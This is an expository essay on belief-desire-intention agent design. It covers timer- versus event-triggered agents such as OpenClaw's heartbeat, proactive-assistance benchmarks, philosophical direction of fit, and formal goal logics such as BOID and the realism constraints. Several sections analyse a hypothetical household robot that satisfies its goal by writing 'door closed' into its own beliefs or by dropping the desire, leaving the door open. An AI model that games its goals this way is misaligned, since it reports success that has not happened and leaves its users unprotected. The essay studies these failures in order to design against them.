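The committed agent scored higher on average at every rate, though not by a huge amount, and beyond a certain point more commitment made no difference. Its advantage grew as the world sped up, peaked, and then shrank, and both agents did badly at the fastest rate. Pollack attributes the rise to the time thinking takes. In a slow world there are few new options and plenty of time to consider them, while in a faster one there are more options and less time for each. But when the world changes very quickly, an agent can complete only a small share of its tasks, so passing up a good option hurts its score more.

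The results are a good reason not to let every new reading interrupt the robot, but they do not show that a household robot should ignore almost everything until it has finished a task. The override matters because a missed fire could destroy the house, whereas an agent that misses a hole in Tileworld loses some points. The experiment also did not include a regular check of the agent's desires, so it cannot be used to decide how often to run one.

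### Language-model agents with a timer

Developers of language-model agents have to make similar choices. On its own, a language model does nothing until it receives text, and then it produces text in response. To turn it into an agent, developers add software that stores information, operates tools such as a browser, and decides when to call the model. Agiollo and Omicini note that such agents often hold their understanding of the world as text, which one can treat as a set of beliefs.

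One example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people can run on their own computers. According to *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026), it uses both event-driven and time-triggered processes. An incoming message is an event. The main timer is the *heartbeat*. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), drawing on OpenClaw's documentation, reports that the program prompts the model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour in some setups, to read a checklist and report anything that needs attention. If the model replies with a code meaning all is well, the program discards the reply. Otherwise, it sends the user an alert. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), which examined the source code from March 2026, also gives the default as 30 minutes.

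By the same arithmetic as for the household robot, a 30-minute heartbeat means 48 calls to the model a day and an average delay of 15 minutes. Users can reduce the number of calls by limiting the heartbeat to certain hours. OpenClaw also has a separate scheduler for tasks with a known time, which can run a job at an exact time or once after a set delay. This suits a reminder about a three o'clock meeting, which a heartbeat might deliver too late.

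An agent that runs on a timer is not necessarily goal-driven in Bulos's sense, because what wakes an agent and where its reasoning starts are separate choices. If a checklist item is "the calendar should contain no double bookings", the model starts from a desired state and checks whether it holds. If the item is "read any new email", the model starts from data, and the timer only determines how often it looks. Conversely, a user's message could lead the agent to review its whole checklist.

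The heartbeat also shares a weakness with the desire check. If the model wrongly concludes that all is well, the program discards its reply, and the user sees what they would see if nothing were wrong.

*A Life of Its Own* (2026) compares the code of several AI companions and finds different ways of combining events with timers. In a program called pulse, activity resets the heartbeat timer. This keeps the heartbeat from interrupting a conversation, but the heartbeat never runs if messages keep arriving before the timer expires. Scheduled tasks can also activate pulse, which reduces this risk. Without them, pulse would have the same problem as a household robot whose routine checks stay at the bottom of its list.

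Another program, Leon, searches its memory and the current context for things to raise with the user, and may find none. If the user declines a suggestion, Leon waits longer before making another, in effect adjusting its own threshold. Bratman and colleagues had suggested a similar adjustment for their override, which an agent might make less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation, or more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

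### Knowing when to help

The household robot has a table of desires that its designer wrote. An assistant with no such table has to work out what its user wants, often from little information. Recent benchmarks of "proactive" assistance mostly test this ability. They measure whether a model that is already running recognises a need, not whether a timer or an event should wake it.

A common measure is the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of the agent's offers that were wanted, with recall *R*, the share of real needs that it noticed:

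F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Suppose an assistant wakes 480 times in ten days, and the user needs help on 20 of those occasions. The assistant notices 16 of the needs, but also offers help on 46 of the 460 occasions when the user doesn't need it. Its recall is 80%, and it correctly stays silent on 90% of the occasions when help isn't needed. But only 16 of its 62 offers are useful, so its precision is 26% and its F1 score is 39%. More frequent checks therefore create more chances for false alarms, which the calculation for the household robot did not include.

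Real scores leave plenty of room for such errors. *HALO* (2026) reports that Lu and colleagues reached an F1 score of 66.47% in 2024 with agents trained to propose tasks from a user's observed activity. *PASK* (2026) gave models a user profile and a single fragment of what the user was doing or saying, and asked whether the user needed help and of what kind. On the cases where help was needed, the scores included:

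| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 83.3 |
| *PASK*'s own trained model | 83.1 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 71.2 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 66.5 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 29.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 18.8 |

Most of these are small, inexpensive models, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so the scores do not show what the best current models can do. GPT-5-Nano did slightly better than the larger GPT-5-Mini, which suggests that noticing a simple need depends on more than general ability. A high score here does not make a model a good assistant, since a model that always offered help would miss nobody who needed it. *PASK* found that many models were good at helping or at staying silent, but not at both.

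An agent that can complete a task may also fail to notice that the task needs doing. *π-Bench* (2026) tested assistants on 100 tasks for five fictional users who left some of their needs unstated, and found a clear distinction between completing tasks and being proactive. Earlier interaction with the user helped the assistants work out unstated needs in later tasks.

More reasoning can even make an agent's decisions worse. In an example from *ProAgentBench* (2026), a user is browsing with several tabs open and does not need help. A model that answers directly gets this right. When the model reasons step by step, it notes that it cannot tell what the user is doing, then guesses that the user may be having difficulty, and finally offers to find information. This is only one case, but it shows how an agent can treat its own guess as new data and form a goal from it.

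When an assistant is unsure, it can ask the user. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats silence, asking, helping and acting as alternatives within a single decision. Asking resembles the household robot's observation goals, such as looking at a door, except that it interrupts the user. *HALO* also considers whether the assistant has permission to act. An assistant may have enough evidence to remind somebody that they are running out of something without having the authority to buy more.

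## Making a desire true and merely believing it true

If the robot wants the door closed and its goal-driven check finds `door(close)` among its beliefs, the robot has nothing to do. But the check gives this result no matter how the belief got there, and it also passes if the robot no longer has the desire.

Suppose the door is open, the robot believes it is open, and it wants the door closed. It can end the disagreement in three ways:

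| What the robot does | Door | Belief | Desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Open | Open | Closed |
| Closes the door and observes the result | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Writes `door(close)` into its beliefs | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Gives up the desire | Open | Open | None |

After any of these changes, the check finds no unsatisfied desire. But the motive behind the desire was to protect the house, and only closing the door does that.

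Giving up the desire at least leaves the robot with a true belief, and sometimes it is the right choice. If the household installs a lockable outer door, nobody needs the inner one closed any more. But if the robot deletes the desire because its arm is broken, the house is as exposed as before, and the robot no longer has a reason to call for help.

The philosopher Jon Elster called the second kind of adjustment, when people make it, adaptive preference formation. His 1983 book *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox changes a belief as well as a desire, since it decides how the grapes taste without any evidence. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) gives a simpler case, in which someone who wants to see Paris becomes content with not having seen it and loses the desire.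 That person need not believe anything false about Paris.

Dropping a goal is a smaller step than giving up a desire. When the robot finds the door jammed and stops pushing, it still has the desire and can find it again at the next check.

### The shopper and the detective

Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call *direction of fit*. A belief that doesn't match the world should be changed to fit it, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world calls for changing the world. An agent that wants an open door closed should therefore close the door, not just change its stored belief to say that the door is closed.

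The usual illustration is a story Elizabeth Anscombe told in 1957, which Frost (2012) quotes in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*. A man shops in town with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he cannot correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective can correct it by changing the word.

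The robot's desires are like the shopping list, and its beliefs are like the detective's record. The three ways of reaching agreement correspond to the man going back to buy butter, the detective falsifying the record, and the man crossing butter off the list. Anscombe added that the list has the same relation to the shopping whether the man wrote it himself or his wife gave it to him as an order. Likewise, an order from the robot's master has the same direction of fit as the robot's own desires.

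Later philosophers applied the story to beliefs and desires in general, which Frost thinks was a mistake. Frost reads Anscombe as comparing a mental state, which can be a mistaken judgement, with an event, which can be a mistaken performance. Frost also denies that the two directions mirror each other. Every false belief should be given up, but nobody thinks the world should change to fit a desire to commit murder. The household robot has a milder version of this problem. It should correct every false belief about the window, but it cannot satisfy both its desire for fresh air and its desire to keep the rain out.

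### Two attempts to say what the difference is

The story shows where the mistake lies, but not what makes one state a belief and another a desire. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith tried to explain the difference by what each state tends to do. If the door looks open to someone, a belief that it is closed tends to disappear, while a desire for it to be closed tends to remain and disposes the person to close it.

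Smith's account requires only a disposition because people don't act on everything they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has run out and is unwilling to go shopping. She wants a mango even though she isn't trying to get one.

Sobel and Copp object that a perception makes a person give up a belief only if the person trusts the perception. On a hot, dry road, experienced drivers often seem to see puddles ahead but have no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Smith could add that the person must take the perception to be accurate, but that is itself a belief, so the account would use belief to explain what a belief is.

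Lloyd Humberstone considered this circularity in 1992 and thought it harmless, because he did not read Smith as analysing the concept of belief. Sobel and Copp disagree, since Smith offered his account as an answer to the question of what a desire is. Frost points to a note in which Smith gives a fallback, that the real difference lies in whole packages of dispositions, not just this one. Sobel and Copp leave room for such an account. They suggest that beliefs and desires may also differ in their roles in inference, for example, and that direction of fit may be only a metaphor.

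The objection matters less for a robot. A designer can identify the sensor and the two databases without defining what a belief is. When the sensor sends "open", the program replaces `door(close)` in the belief database but leaves it in the desire database, where it can lead to action. If the program should ignore some readings, as the driver ignores the puddles, the designer must specify which ones.

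Humberstone's own account turns on what people intend about their beliefs and desires. If *Bp* means that a person believes *p*, *Wp* means that the person wants *p*, and the slash means "given that", the two directions of fit are:

```
belief:  Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)
desire:  Intend(p / Wp)
```

A person who believes *p* intends not to believe it if it is false. A person who desires *p* intends it to come about, given that they want it. These intentions are second-order because they concern the person's own attitudes. This account explains why wishful thinking is a failure by the thinker's own standards, and not only by an observer's.

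People do not intend to satisfy all their desires, which is a problem for Humberstone's account. A smoker who has quit may want a cigarette but intend never to have another. Humberstone's account implies that the smoker also intends to have the cigarette. Frost reports that Humberstone accepts the point and replies that "intend" is too strong a word here. But Humberstone offers no better word, and he had already argued against using "desire" or "value" in the formula for belief, so his reply avoids the counterexample by leaving a gap in the theory.

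Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, finds similar faults in Smith's and Humberstone's accounts and returns to explaining the difference between beliefs and desires in terms of reasons. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's definition, which is roughly that a state is a desire for *P* if, when *P* is false, it gives the person "a subjective reason to make P the case". This fits the robot at the open door, since wanting the door closed is a reason to close it but no reason to believe that it is closed. Sobel and Copp had argued against normative accounts because they think a state has to be a belief before the rules for beliefs can apply to it. A designer who has to stop a robot from rewriting its database can use the rule whether the state or the rule comes first.

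### Writing "achieve" and "believe" in a program

A programming language can mark the difference explicitly. In the Procedural Reasoning System, a goal describes a stretch of behaviour, and a symbol shows how the state *p* figures in it. Georgeff and Lansky define four such expressions:

| Expression | Behaviour it describes | Example, if *p* is "the door is closed" |
|---|---|---|
| `(! p)` | *p* is true at the end | Closing the door |
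| `(? p)` | *p* is true at the start, and a test confirms it | Checking that the door is closed |
| `(# p)` | *p* is true throughout | Keeping the door closed |
| `(=> p)` | The program places *p* in its database | Recording that the door is closed |

They add that `(=> p)` can also be written as `(! (belief p))`, which describes achieving the belief that *p*. In this notation, the instructions to close the door and to believe it closed differ only by the word `belief`. Both are useful. A robot that has just seen the closed door needs `(=> p)` to record what it saw, and `(=> p)` does harm only when it replaces `(! p)`.

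van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, draw the same distinction in temporal logic, where ◇ means "at some point":

- ◇*p* is the goal that the door be closed at some point.
- ◇*Bp* is the goal that the agent believe at some point that the door is closed.
- ◇(*Bp* ∨ *B*¬*p*) is a query goal, the goal of believing either that the door is closed or that it isn't.

The query goal corresponds to the robot's observation goals. Either answer satisfies it, so the robot has no reason to prefer one. An agent with the goal ◇*Bp* prefers the answer "closed", because only that answer satisfies its goal. But none of these formulas requires the belief to be true, so the robot can satisfy even a query goal by forming a false belief. The sensible reading of Bulos's requirement is ◇(*p* ∧ *Bp*), meaning that at some point the door is closed and the robot believes it is.

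A goal can also be about someone else's belief. For example, the robot may want its master to know that the door is closed. If the goal were only that its master *believe* this, the robot could satisfy it by lying. The formula would again have to include *p* to rule that out.

### When a plan records its own success

Bulos's program can record a desire as fulfilled without checking that it is. Each stored plan lists its effects, and after the robot carries out the plan, an instruction called `updateBeliefs` writes those effects into its current beliefs. The recharging plan includes a check on the power meter before the program records "full". But a plan to go to the door and push it could list "door closed" as its effect without any such check. If the door bounced open again, the robot would still believe it was closed.

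The recharging plan has a subtler problem. The designer specified the desire behind it as a full reading on the power meter, which is only evidence that the battery is charged. A separate rule infers from a full reading that the power supply is sufficient. If the meter jams at "full", the robot's desire is satisfied even though the battery may be nearly flat.

Recording an action's expected effects is reasonable because checking every result takes time and some results are hard to observe. A robot that has switched off a lamp in the next room may do better to assume that the switch worked than to go and look. The mistake is to treat the assumption as being as certain as an observation. Beliefs in Bulos can include a degree of confidence, but in the recharging example the plan records its effect with a confidence of 1.0, the same as the original meter reading. A lower value would at least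 allow a later check to flag the entry for verification.

A better method is to test for the goal separately from the plan. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues illustrate this with a hungry cat in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*. The cat believes there is food on the table, so it jumps onto a chair and then onto the table, but somebody has moved the food. Every step of the plan has worked, but the cat has not reached any food, so it should keep its goal and look elsewhere. A program that recorded "reached the food" at the end of the jump would make the cat stop looking while it was still hungry.

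They write such a goal as Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*). The agent uses the set of plans *P* to bring about *s*, and gives up if the failure condition *f* becomes true. For the cat, *f* is that there is no food anywhere. If the agent finishes a plan and neither *s* nor *f* holds, it tries again. If the cat comes across food on a shelf partway through a plan, *s* is true and it can abandon the rest.

But the program still tests a belief. Winikoff and colleagues introduce a goal as a description of a state of the world, but define *s* and *f* as formulas about the agent's beliefs. Their plan language also has an instruction, `+b`, which adds the belief *b*. A cat on the empty table could therefore end its goal with a one-line plan that adds the belief that there is food on the table. The formal rules do not exclude this plan, though no sensible designer would include it.

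### A goal that lasts until the agent believes it achieved

The same feature appears in one of the best-known definitions in agent theory. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, wanted to make explicit when an agent can drop its goals. Their *persistent goal* is a goal to which an agent *x* has committed itself:

```
(P-GOAL x p)  =  (GOAL x (LATER p))
            and  (BEL x ¬p)
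            and  (BEFORE ((BEL x p) or (BEL x □¬p))
                         ¬(GOAL x (LATER p)))
```

`LATER p` means that *p* is false now and will be true at some point, and `□¬p` means that *p* will never be true. In words, the agent has a persistent goal that *p* if:

- it has the goal that *p* become true later;
- it believes that *p* is not true now;
- it will not give up the goal before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

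The last condition is the commitment. A robot with the persistent goal of closing the door cannot drop it because the phone rings, although it may answer the phone first. The condition on present belief also has a consequence for a robot that does not know whether the door is open. Such a robot cannot have a persistent goal of closing it, and has to look first, as in Bulos's "verify" case. (Cohen and Levesque further restrict goals by a constraint called realism, which keeps them compatible with the agent's beliefs.)

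Once the robot believes that the door is closed, it no longer meets the second condition, so the persistent goal ends. The definition does not require the belief to be true, so a robot may stop if it wrongly believes that it has closed the door or that the door is permanently jammed.

If the definition said "*p* is true" instead of "believes that *p* is true", no robot could follow it. The robot would have to carry on until the door was closed, whatever it believed about the door. But it would need some way of telling when the door was closed, and whatever it used for that would give it another belief. An agent can apply Cohen and Levesque's version, but that version lets a false belief end the goal.

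### A sensor stuck on "closed"

A faulty sensor shows how much this costs. Suppose the robot reads a door sensor at every check, and the sensor is stuck on "closed". The robot can then learn that the door is open only from another source, such as its master. There are four combinations of the actual door and the robot's belief about it:

| | Robot believes the door is open | Robot believes the door is closed |
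|---|---|---|
| Door is open | Acts correctly and goes to close it | Stops by mistake and leaves it open |
| Door is closed | Acts by mistake and goes to close it | Stops correctly and leaves it alone |

The door is open, and the robot believes it is open because its master has just said so. The robot sets off to close the door, but if it reads the sensor on the way, it comes to believe the door is closed. Its persistent goal then ends, and the robot stops halfway across the room with the door still open.

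*The door is closed, and the robot believes it is open.* Somebody shut the door after the master spoke. If the robot reads the sensor on the way, the reading happens to be right and saves it the rest of the trip. Otherwise, it goes to the door needlessly.

When the door is closed and the robot believes it is closed, the robot is right to do nothing. But it would believe this even if the door were open, so it is right only because the door happens to be closed.

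If the door is open but the robot believes it is closed, none of the robot's own mechanisms can detect the error. Giving the belief an expiry time doesn't help, because the robot renews it from the same sensor.

Needless action is easier to correct than stopping too soon. If a robot that wants a door closed wrongly believes it is open, the robot goes to the door and may discover its mistake there, but it has no reason to go if it wrongly believes the door is already closed.

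Reading the sensor more often is no help either. Suppose that the door is open 10% of the time, there is a 1% chance that the sensor is stuck on "closed", and a working sensor is always right. These are invented figures. A reading of "closed" then leaves a chance of about 1 in 900 that the door is open:

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9) ≈ 0.0011

If each reading had an independent 1% chance of missing an open door, a second reading would reduce the chance that the door is open despite the readings to about 1 in 90,000. But a stuck sensor is wrong every time, so after ten readings that chance is still about 1 in 900.

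A camera can do better because it fails for different reasons. Suppose it mistakes an open door for a closed one 5% of the time, whether or not the sensor is stuck, and never makes the opposite mistake. If the sensor and the camera both indicate "closed", the chance that the door is open falls to about 1 in 18,000. If the sensor is stuck and the door is open, the camera detects the open door 95% of the time. The robot then has a reason to go to the door and can correct the one mistake that would otherwise last.

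If a real camera could also report a closed door as open, a disagreement between the camera and the sensor would not show which was wrong. The robot could find out by opening the door fully and reading the sensor again. If the sensor still reads "closed", it is faulty. This test requires the robot to briefly make its desire false. It has reason to do so only if it wants the door closed, not merely a reading of "closed".

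Independent sensing has limits. In a dark room, the camera might fail every time, and looking again would help no more than rereading the stuck sensor. The camera also corrects only beliefs that the robot has a reason to check. If the robot has already entered "door closed" in its database with full confidence because its plan lists that as an effect, it needs a rule that makes it look after pushing the door.

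### Can an agent aim at the world?

A robot that wants the door closed stops when it believes the door is closed, and so does a robot that wants only to believe it. If both have good sensors and cannot edit their own databases, they might behave identically for years. One could conclude that an agent never really aims at the world, and that the robot's own goal is a database entry, while the closed door is its designer's goal.

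But two agents can stop at the same point and still choose different ways of getting there. Suppose a robot can predict the results of its plans, and that writing to its own database is one of the actions available to it. It knows that the door is open, and that nobody else is around to close it. Its estimates might be:

| Plan | Chance that the door ends up closed | Chance that the robot ends up believing it is closed |
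|---|---|---|
| Push the door and look | 95% | 95% |
| Write `door(close)` into the database | 0% | 100% |

A robot that wants a door closed will push it if it ranks its plans by how likely they are to close the door, but will write "the door is closed" in its database if it ranks them by how likely they are to make it believe that. It makes both estimates from its present beliefs, so it can aim to change the world without getting outside those beliefs. It only has to choose plans by the expected state of the door rather than the expected contents of its database.

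The robot's aim would also affect how it treats its sensors. If it aims to have the door closed, repairing the stuck sensor is worth some effort, because a working sensor would reveal an open door. If it aims only to believe the door is closed, it has nothing to gain from the repair and might lose that belief.

This reply works for an agent that can compare such plans, but Bulos's robot is simpler. All its direct goals are states of the room, so it has no plan for satisfying a desire by editing its beliefs. The robot can be said to aim at the world, but mostly because its designer left out the option of editing beliefs. If somebody added that option to the list, nothing in the detection program would rank it below closing the door.

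There is still a reason to describe even a simple robot as aiming to close the door, rather than just to believe it closed. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The physical mandate for belief-goal psychology*, argue that one can legitimately explain some events by later ones, much as people explain actions by their purposes, but that such explanations also need something like fallible beliefs. For example, one could say that the robot crosses the room because the door will end up closed. This explanation fails when the robot stands still beside an open door, unless one adds that it believes the door is closed. The false belief then explains why the robot missed its goal, whereas if its goal had been only to have the belief, it would have succeeded.

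An agent that aims to make something true, and not merely to believe it, can therefore still be misled by a false belief that it has no reason to doubt. If a robot's sensor is stuck on "closed", and the robot has no camera and doesn't suspect a fault, it will leave the door open even if its goal is a closed door. But its aim can give it a reason to look for a second source of evidence before it stops, and to close the door if that source shows it open.

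## Rules that stop desires from overriding beliefs

Bulos's robot keeps its desires and beliefs in separate databases and only compares them. An agent that plans a day out must also combine what it expects with what it wants. A program that draws conclusions from both beliefs and desires may reach opposite answers to the same question and then need a rule for which answer to keep.

Thomason (2010), in *Desires and Defaults*, a later version of a paper from 2000, gives the example of a hiker who reasons from three premises:

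1. Rain is on the way.
2. Rain will make the hiker wet.
3. If rain does come, the hiker would still prefer to stay dry.

The two beliefs lead to the conclusion that the hiker will get wet. If a program also treats a desire as a reason to draw a conclusion, premises 1 and 3 lead to the conclusion that the hiker will stay dry. Only the first conclusion is acceptable, since disliking rain does not keep the hiker dry. Thomason adds that this holds even if the beliefs are uncertain. A stronger dislike of getting wet would not give the hiker a reason to expect to stay dry, though a better forecast could.

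Concluding that something will happen because one wants it would also make planning pointless. Suppose a woman is out, believes her umbrella is at home, and wants to have it with her in an hour. If wanting the umbrella were enough for her to conclude that she will have it, waiting for an hour would count as a successful plan.

### Beliefs and desires as defaults

Thomason lets desires support conclusions because he wants a program to work out its own goals as it plans. Standard planners take their goals as given, but people often change their goals while planning. For example, someone who works out the cost of a holiday may decide to visit fewer places.

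Thomason's method uses *default logic*, which Raymond Reiter devised for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. A default has the form "if *A*, conclude *C*, unless something contradicts *C*". Thomason's example is a porch light. He has a reason to believe it is on, because it was on when he last saw it, and a reason to believe it is off, because he asked his daughter to turn it off. She is reliable, so all things considered he believes it is off.

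He treats desires in the same way. Wanting a long holiday is a reason to make it a goal, but the belief that no time off is available, a stronger desire to save money, or an existing intention may override that desire. Desires that are not overridden become goals.

An agent's starting point has three parts, ⟨*M*, *N*ᴮ, *N*ᴰ⟩. *M* contains facts that the agent will not give up, *N*ᴮ its belief defaults, and *N*ᴰ its desire defaults. The program applies the defaults until none adds anything new, and the resulting set of conclusions is an *extension*. Beliefs take priority because the program may not apply a desire default that concludes *C* if belief defaults whose conditions already hold would together imply not-*C*. In the hiking example, once "rain" is in the set, the default "if it rains, I'll get wet" rules out "not wet", so the only extension is {rain, wet}.

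This order does not settle conflicts between desires. Thomason continues the example with a wet hiker who would like to change into dry clothes, but would have to walk home for them and dislikes the two extra hours of walking. The logic now produces two extensions, one in which the hiker gets dry and walks farther, and one in which the hiker stays wet and avoids the walk. The choice between them depends on the hiker's preferences.

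### Agent types in BOID

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) extended Thomason's idea to four kinds of rule, for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Intentions are decisions left over from earlier rounds of reasoning. An agent's *type* is the order in which these four take precedence, and is named by their initials. In a BIDO agent, for example, beliefs come first, then intentions, desires and obligations.

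Four letters allow 24 orders, of which six put beliefs first. Broersen and colleagues call agents with these six orders *realistic* and classify them further:

- *Stable* agents put intentions before both desires and obligations (BIOD, BIDO).
- *Selfish* agents put desires before obligations (BIDO, BDIO, BDOI).
- *Social* agents put obligations before desires (BIOD, BOID, BODI).

Suppose an agent intends to go to a conference and believes that a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. It has an obligation to keep the total cost down, which now requires a cheap hotel, but it wants a better one. A BIOD agent puts the obligation first and chooses the cheap hotel, while a BIDO agent puts the desire first and chooses the better one. A designer might reasonably build either, but both put beliefs before desires, so neither agent can decide that the flight was cheap just to make the better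 hotel fit the budget.

Whatever its type, the agent follows the same procedure:

1. It starts with its observations.
2. It finds the rules that are applicable. A rule is applicable if its condition is in the set and the negation of its conclusion is not.
3. It applies the one with the highest priority, and adds the conclusion and whatever follows logically from it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no rule adds anything.

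### The rain example by hand

To see what the order does, take two belief rules and one desire rule:

- *b*₁: It rains.
- *b*₂: If it rains, I get wet.
- *d*₁: I do not get wet.

Both agents below start with no observations:

| Step | Beliefs first | Desires first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b*₁ adds "rain" | *d*₁ adds "not wet" |
| 2 | *b*₂ adds "wet" | *b*₁ adds "rain" |
| 3 | *d*₁ cannot apply, because the set contains "wet" | *b*₂ cannot apply, because the set contains "not wet" |
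| Result | {rain, wet} | {rain, not wet} |

Neither result contains a contradiction, so a consistency check would not find the error. The desire-first agent believes that it will rain and has the rule that rain makes it wet, but it never applies that rule. It then plans as if it will be dry and leaves its spare clothes at home.

The desire can also distort other beliefs. Suppose *b*₂ is a strict law with no exceptions, so the agent includes it from the start. The desire-first agent again begins with "not wet", but the law now implies that it is not raining. This rules out *b*₁, so the agent's desire to stay dry has changed its weather forecast.

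Applying all applicable belief rules before any desire also closes a gap in Thomason's definition. His restriction considers only belief defaults whose conditions the agent has already established. Before the agent concludes that it will rain, no such default implies "wet", so an unconditional desire like *d*₁ could enter the set early. The problem doesn't arise in his hiker example because the desire in premise 3 applies only once "rain" is in the set.

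### Realism, strong realism and weak realism

Other logics of agents express the relation between beliefs and goals with *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things might be. For a given robot, let *B* be the set of worlds compatible with its beliefs and *G* the set compatible with its goals. If the robot does not know whether it is raining, *B* contains some worlds with rain and some without. The robot believes *p* if *p* is true in every world in *B*, and has the goal *p* if *p* is true in every world in *G*.

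Three constraints on these sets are well known. Cohen and Levesque proposed realism, and Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, proposed strong realism. Fasli (2001), in *Heterogeneous BDI Agents I*, sets both beside weak realism, which Rao and Georgeff discussed in 1998:

| Constraint | Relation between the worlds | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Every goal world is also a belief world: *G* ⊆ *B* | If the agent believes *p*, it has the goal *p* |
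| Strong realism | Every belief world contains a goal world as a sub-world; Fasli writes *B* ⊆ *G* | If the agent has the goal *p*, it believes that *p* is achievable |
| Weak realism | At least one world is both: *G* ∩ *B* ≠ ∅ | If the agent has the goal *p*, it does not believe that *p* is impossible |

Rao and Georgeff allow an agent's desires to conflict with one another, but they require its goals to be consistent and the agent to believe those goals are achievable.

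The rule for realism seems odd because a robot that believes its battery is low does not want it to be low. In *BDI Logics*, Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) therefore call Cohen and Levesque's attitude "realistic preference", a desire already filtered through the agent's beliefs. The robot chooses among the worlds it considers possible. The battery is low in all of them, so it is low in any the robot chooses.

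Suppose the robot wants the door closed by evening and can close it unless it has jammed. All three constraints forbid the goal if the robot is certain that the door has jammed. If the robot doesn't know, they disagree:

- Realism allows the goal, because the robot can choose its goal worlds from those in which the door still moves.
- Strong realism forbids it. The jammed door is in one of the belief worlds, and no future in that world includes a closed door.
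- Weak realism allows it, because one belief world in which the door closes is enough.

Fasli calls an agent with strong realism cautious, one with realism enthusiastic, and one with weak realism more balanced. She suggests that an air-traffic controller should be cautious, while a trader on the stock exchange has to accept some risk. For the household robot, the choice depends on how much harm a failed attempt would do. If pushing a jammed door does no harm, the robot may as well try, whereas with strong realism it would investigate first.

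Bratman, and Rao and Georgeff, also proposed nine conditions that a rational agent's attitudes should meet. One is that an agent can intend to do something without being sure it will. In Fasli's table, realism and strong realism each fail three of the nine, and weak realism meets them all. Weak realism therefore best matches their idea of rationality, but it gives a designer the least assurance that the agent's goals are achievable.

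### Why strong realism does not turn wants into beliefs

Strong realism is usually written as Goal(*p*) implies Bel(*p*). Fasli warns that the belief is only that *p* is possible or achievable at some time in the future, and that the formula looks unintuitive when a paper leaves out the part of the logic that deals with time. Read literally, the formula means that the agent believes whatever it wants, which is wishful thinking.

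Rao and Georgeff model each world as a tree with one past and many branching futures, which represent the choices still open. Something is *optional* if it happens on at least one branch and *inevitable* if it happens on all of them. A *sub-world* is the same tree with some branches removed and everything else unchanged.

Suppose the robot stands at an open door and has two options:

- On one branch it pushes the door, and the door closes.
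- On the other it does nothing, and the door stays open.

The belief world contains both branches, so a closed door is optional there. The goal world keeps only the first branch, so a closed door is inevitable there. The robot wants the door to close and believes the door can close, but does not believe that it will.

Only the possibility carries over because the goal world is the belief world with some branches cut off. Every branch in the goal world is also in the belief world, so any option there is also an option in the belief world. But something that happens on every branch of the goal world may not happen on a branch that the robot cut off. Strong realism therefore requires the robot to believe that it has a way to reach its goal, but not that it will succeed.

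The literal reading is correct for facts about the present, because cutting off future branches cannot change whether the door is open now. Under strong realism, a robot that believes the door is open cannot have the goal that it be closed now.

### How a robot can want an open door closed

The last point is a problem for putting beliefs first. Suppose a BOID agent observes that the door is open and has the desire rule "the door is closed". The observation contradicts the desire and keeps it out of the set. If the door were already closed, the desire would be added. The agent would therefore keep the desires it has already satisfied and discard the ones it still needs to act on, which is the reverse of Bulos's goal-driven check. The belief-first hiker has the same problem, because she packs spare clothes but has lost the goal that might have led her to take an umbrella.

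One answer is to attach times to beliefs and goals. "The door is open at noon" does not contradict "the door is closed at five past twelve". Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal already has this form, since the robot believes the door is not closed now and has the goal that it be closed later. Realism still makes the robot "prefer" an open door now, but does not rule out the goal of a closed door later.

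Attaching times to beliefs and desires is not enough, however. Doors rarely close by themselves, so if nobody else is around, the robot has good reason to expect that the door will still be open at five past. That belief contradicts the desire for the door to be closed then, and blocks it again. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, each world is a single sequence of events that includes the robot's own future actions. A robot that expects never to close the door, with nobody else to close it, therefore cannot prefer it closed later. Its goal then depends on a prediction of its own behaviour, which it should be able to change by adopting the goal.

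The other answer is to make beliefs about the future conditional on action. The robot should not believe simply that the door will stay open, but that it will stay open if nobody pushes it and close if the robot does. Neither belief contradicts the desire. Rao and Georgeff get this from the branches of their trees. Thomason gets it by adding planning to his logic, which he then calls BDP. In outline, the program works in three steps:

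1. It computes an extension from its beliefs and desires, such as "the door is open at the start and closed at the end".
2. It adds a candidate plan, which is a list of actions.
3. It sets the desires aside and checks that everything in the result, including the closed door, follows from its beliefs and the actions in the plan.

"Push the door" passes the check, but "Wait" fails because nothing in the robot's beliefs implies that waiting closes a door. The program uses its desires to decide what to plan for, but uses only its beliefs to judge whether the plan works.

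The check also prevents a kind of wishful thinking that a belief-first order allows. Suppose an agent wants decaffeinated coffee, believes that it can have some only if some is available, and has no belief about whether it is. No belief contradicts the desire, so even under a belief-first order "I have decaf" enters the set, and the agent infers that decaf must be available. In BDP the third step fails, since the availability of decaf does not follow from the agent's beliefs and its plan to order a cup. The agent would do better to ask whether decaf is available, which requires an observation goal.

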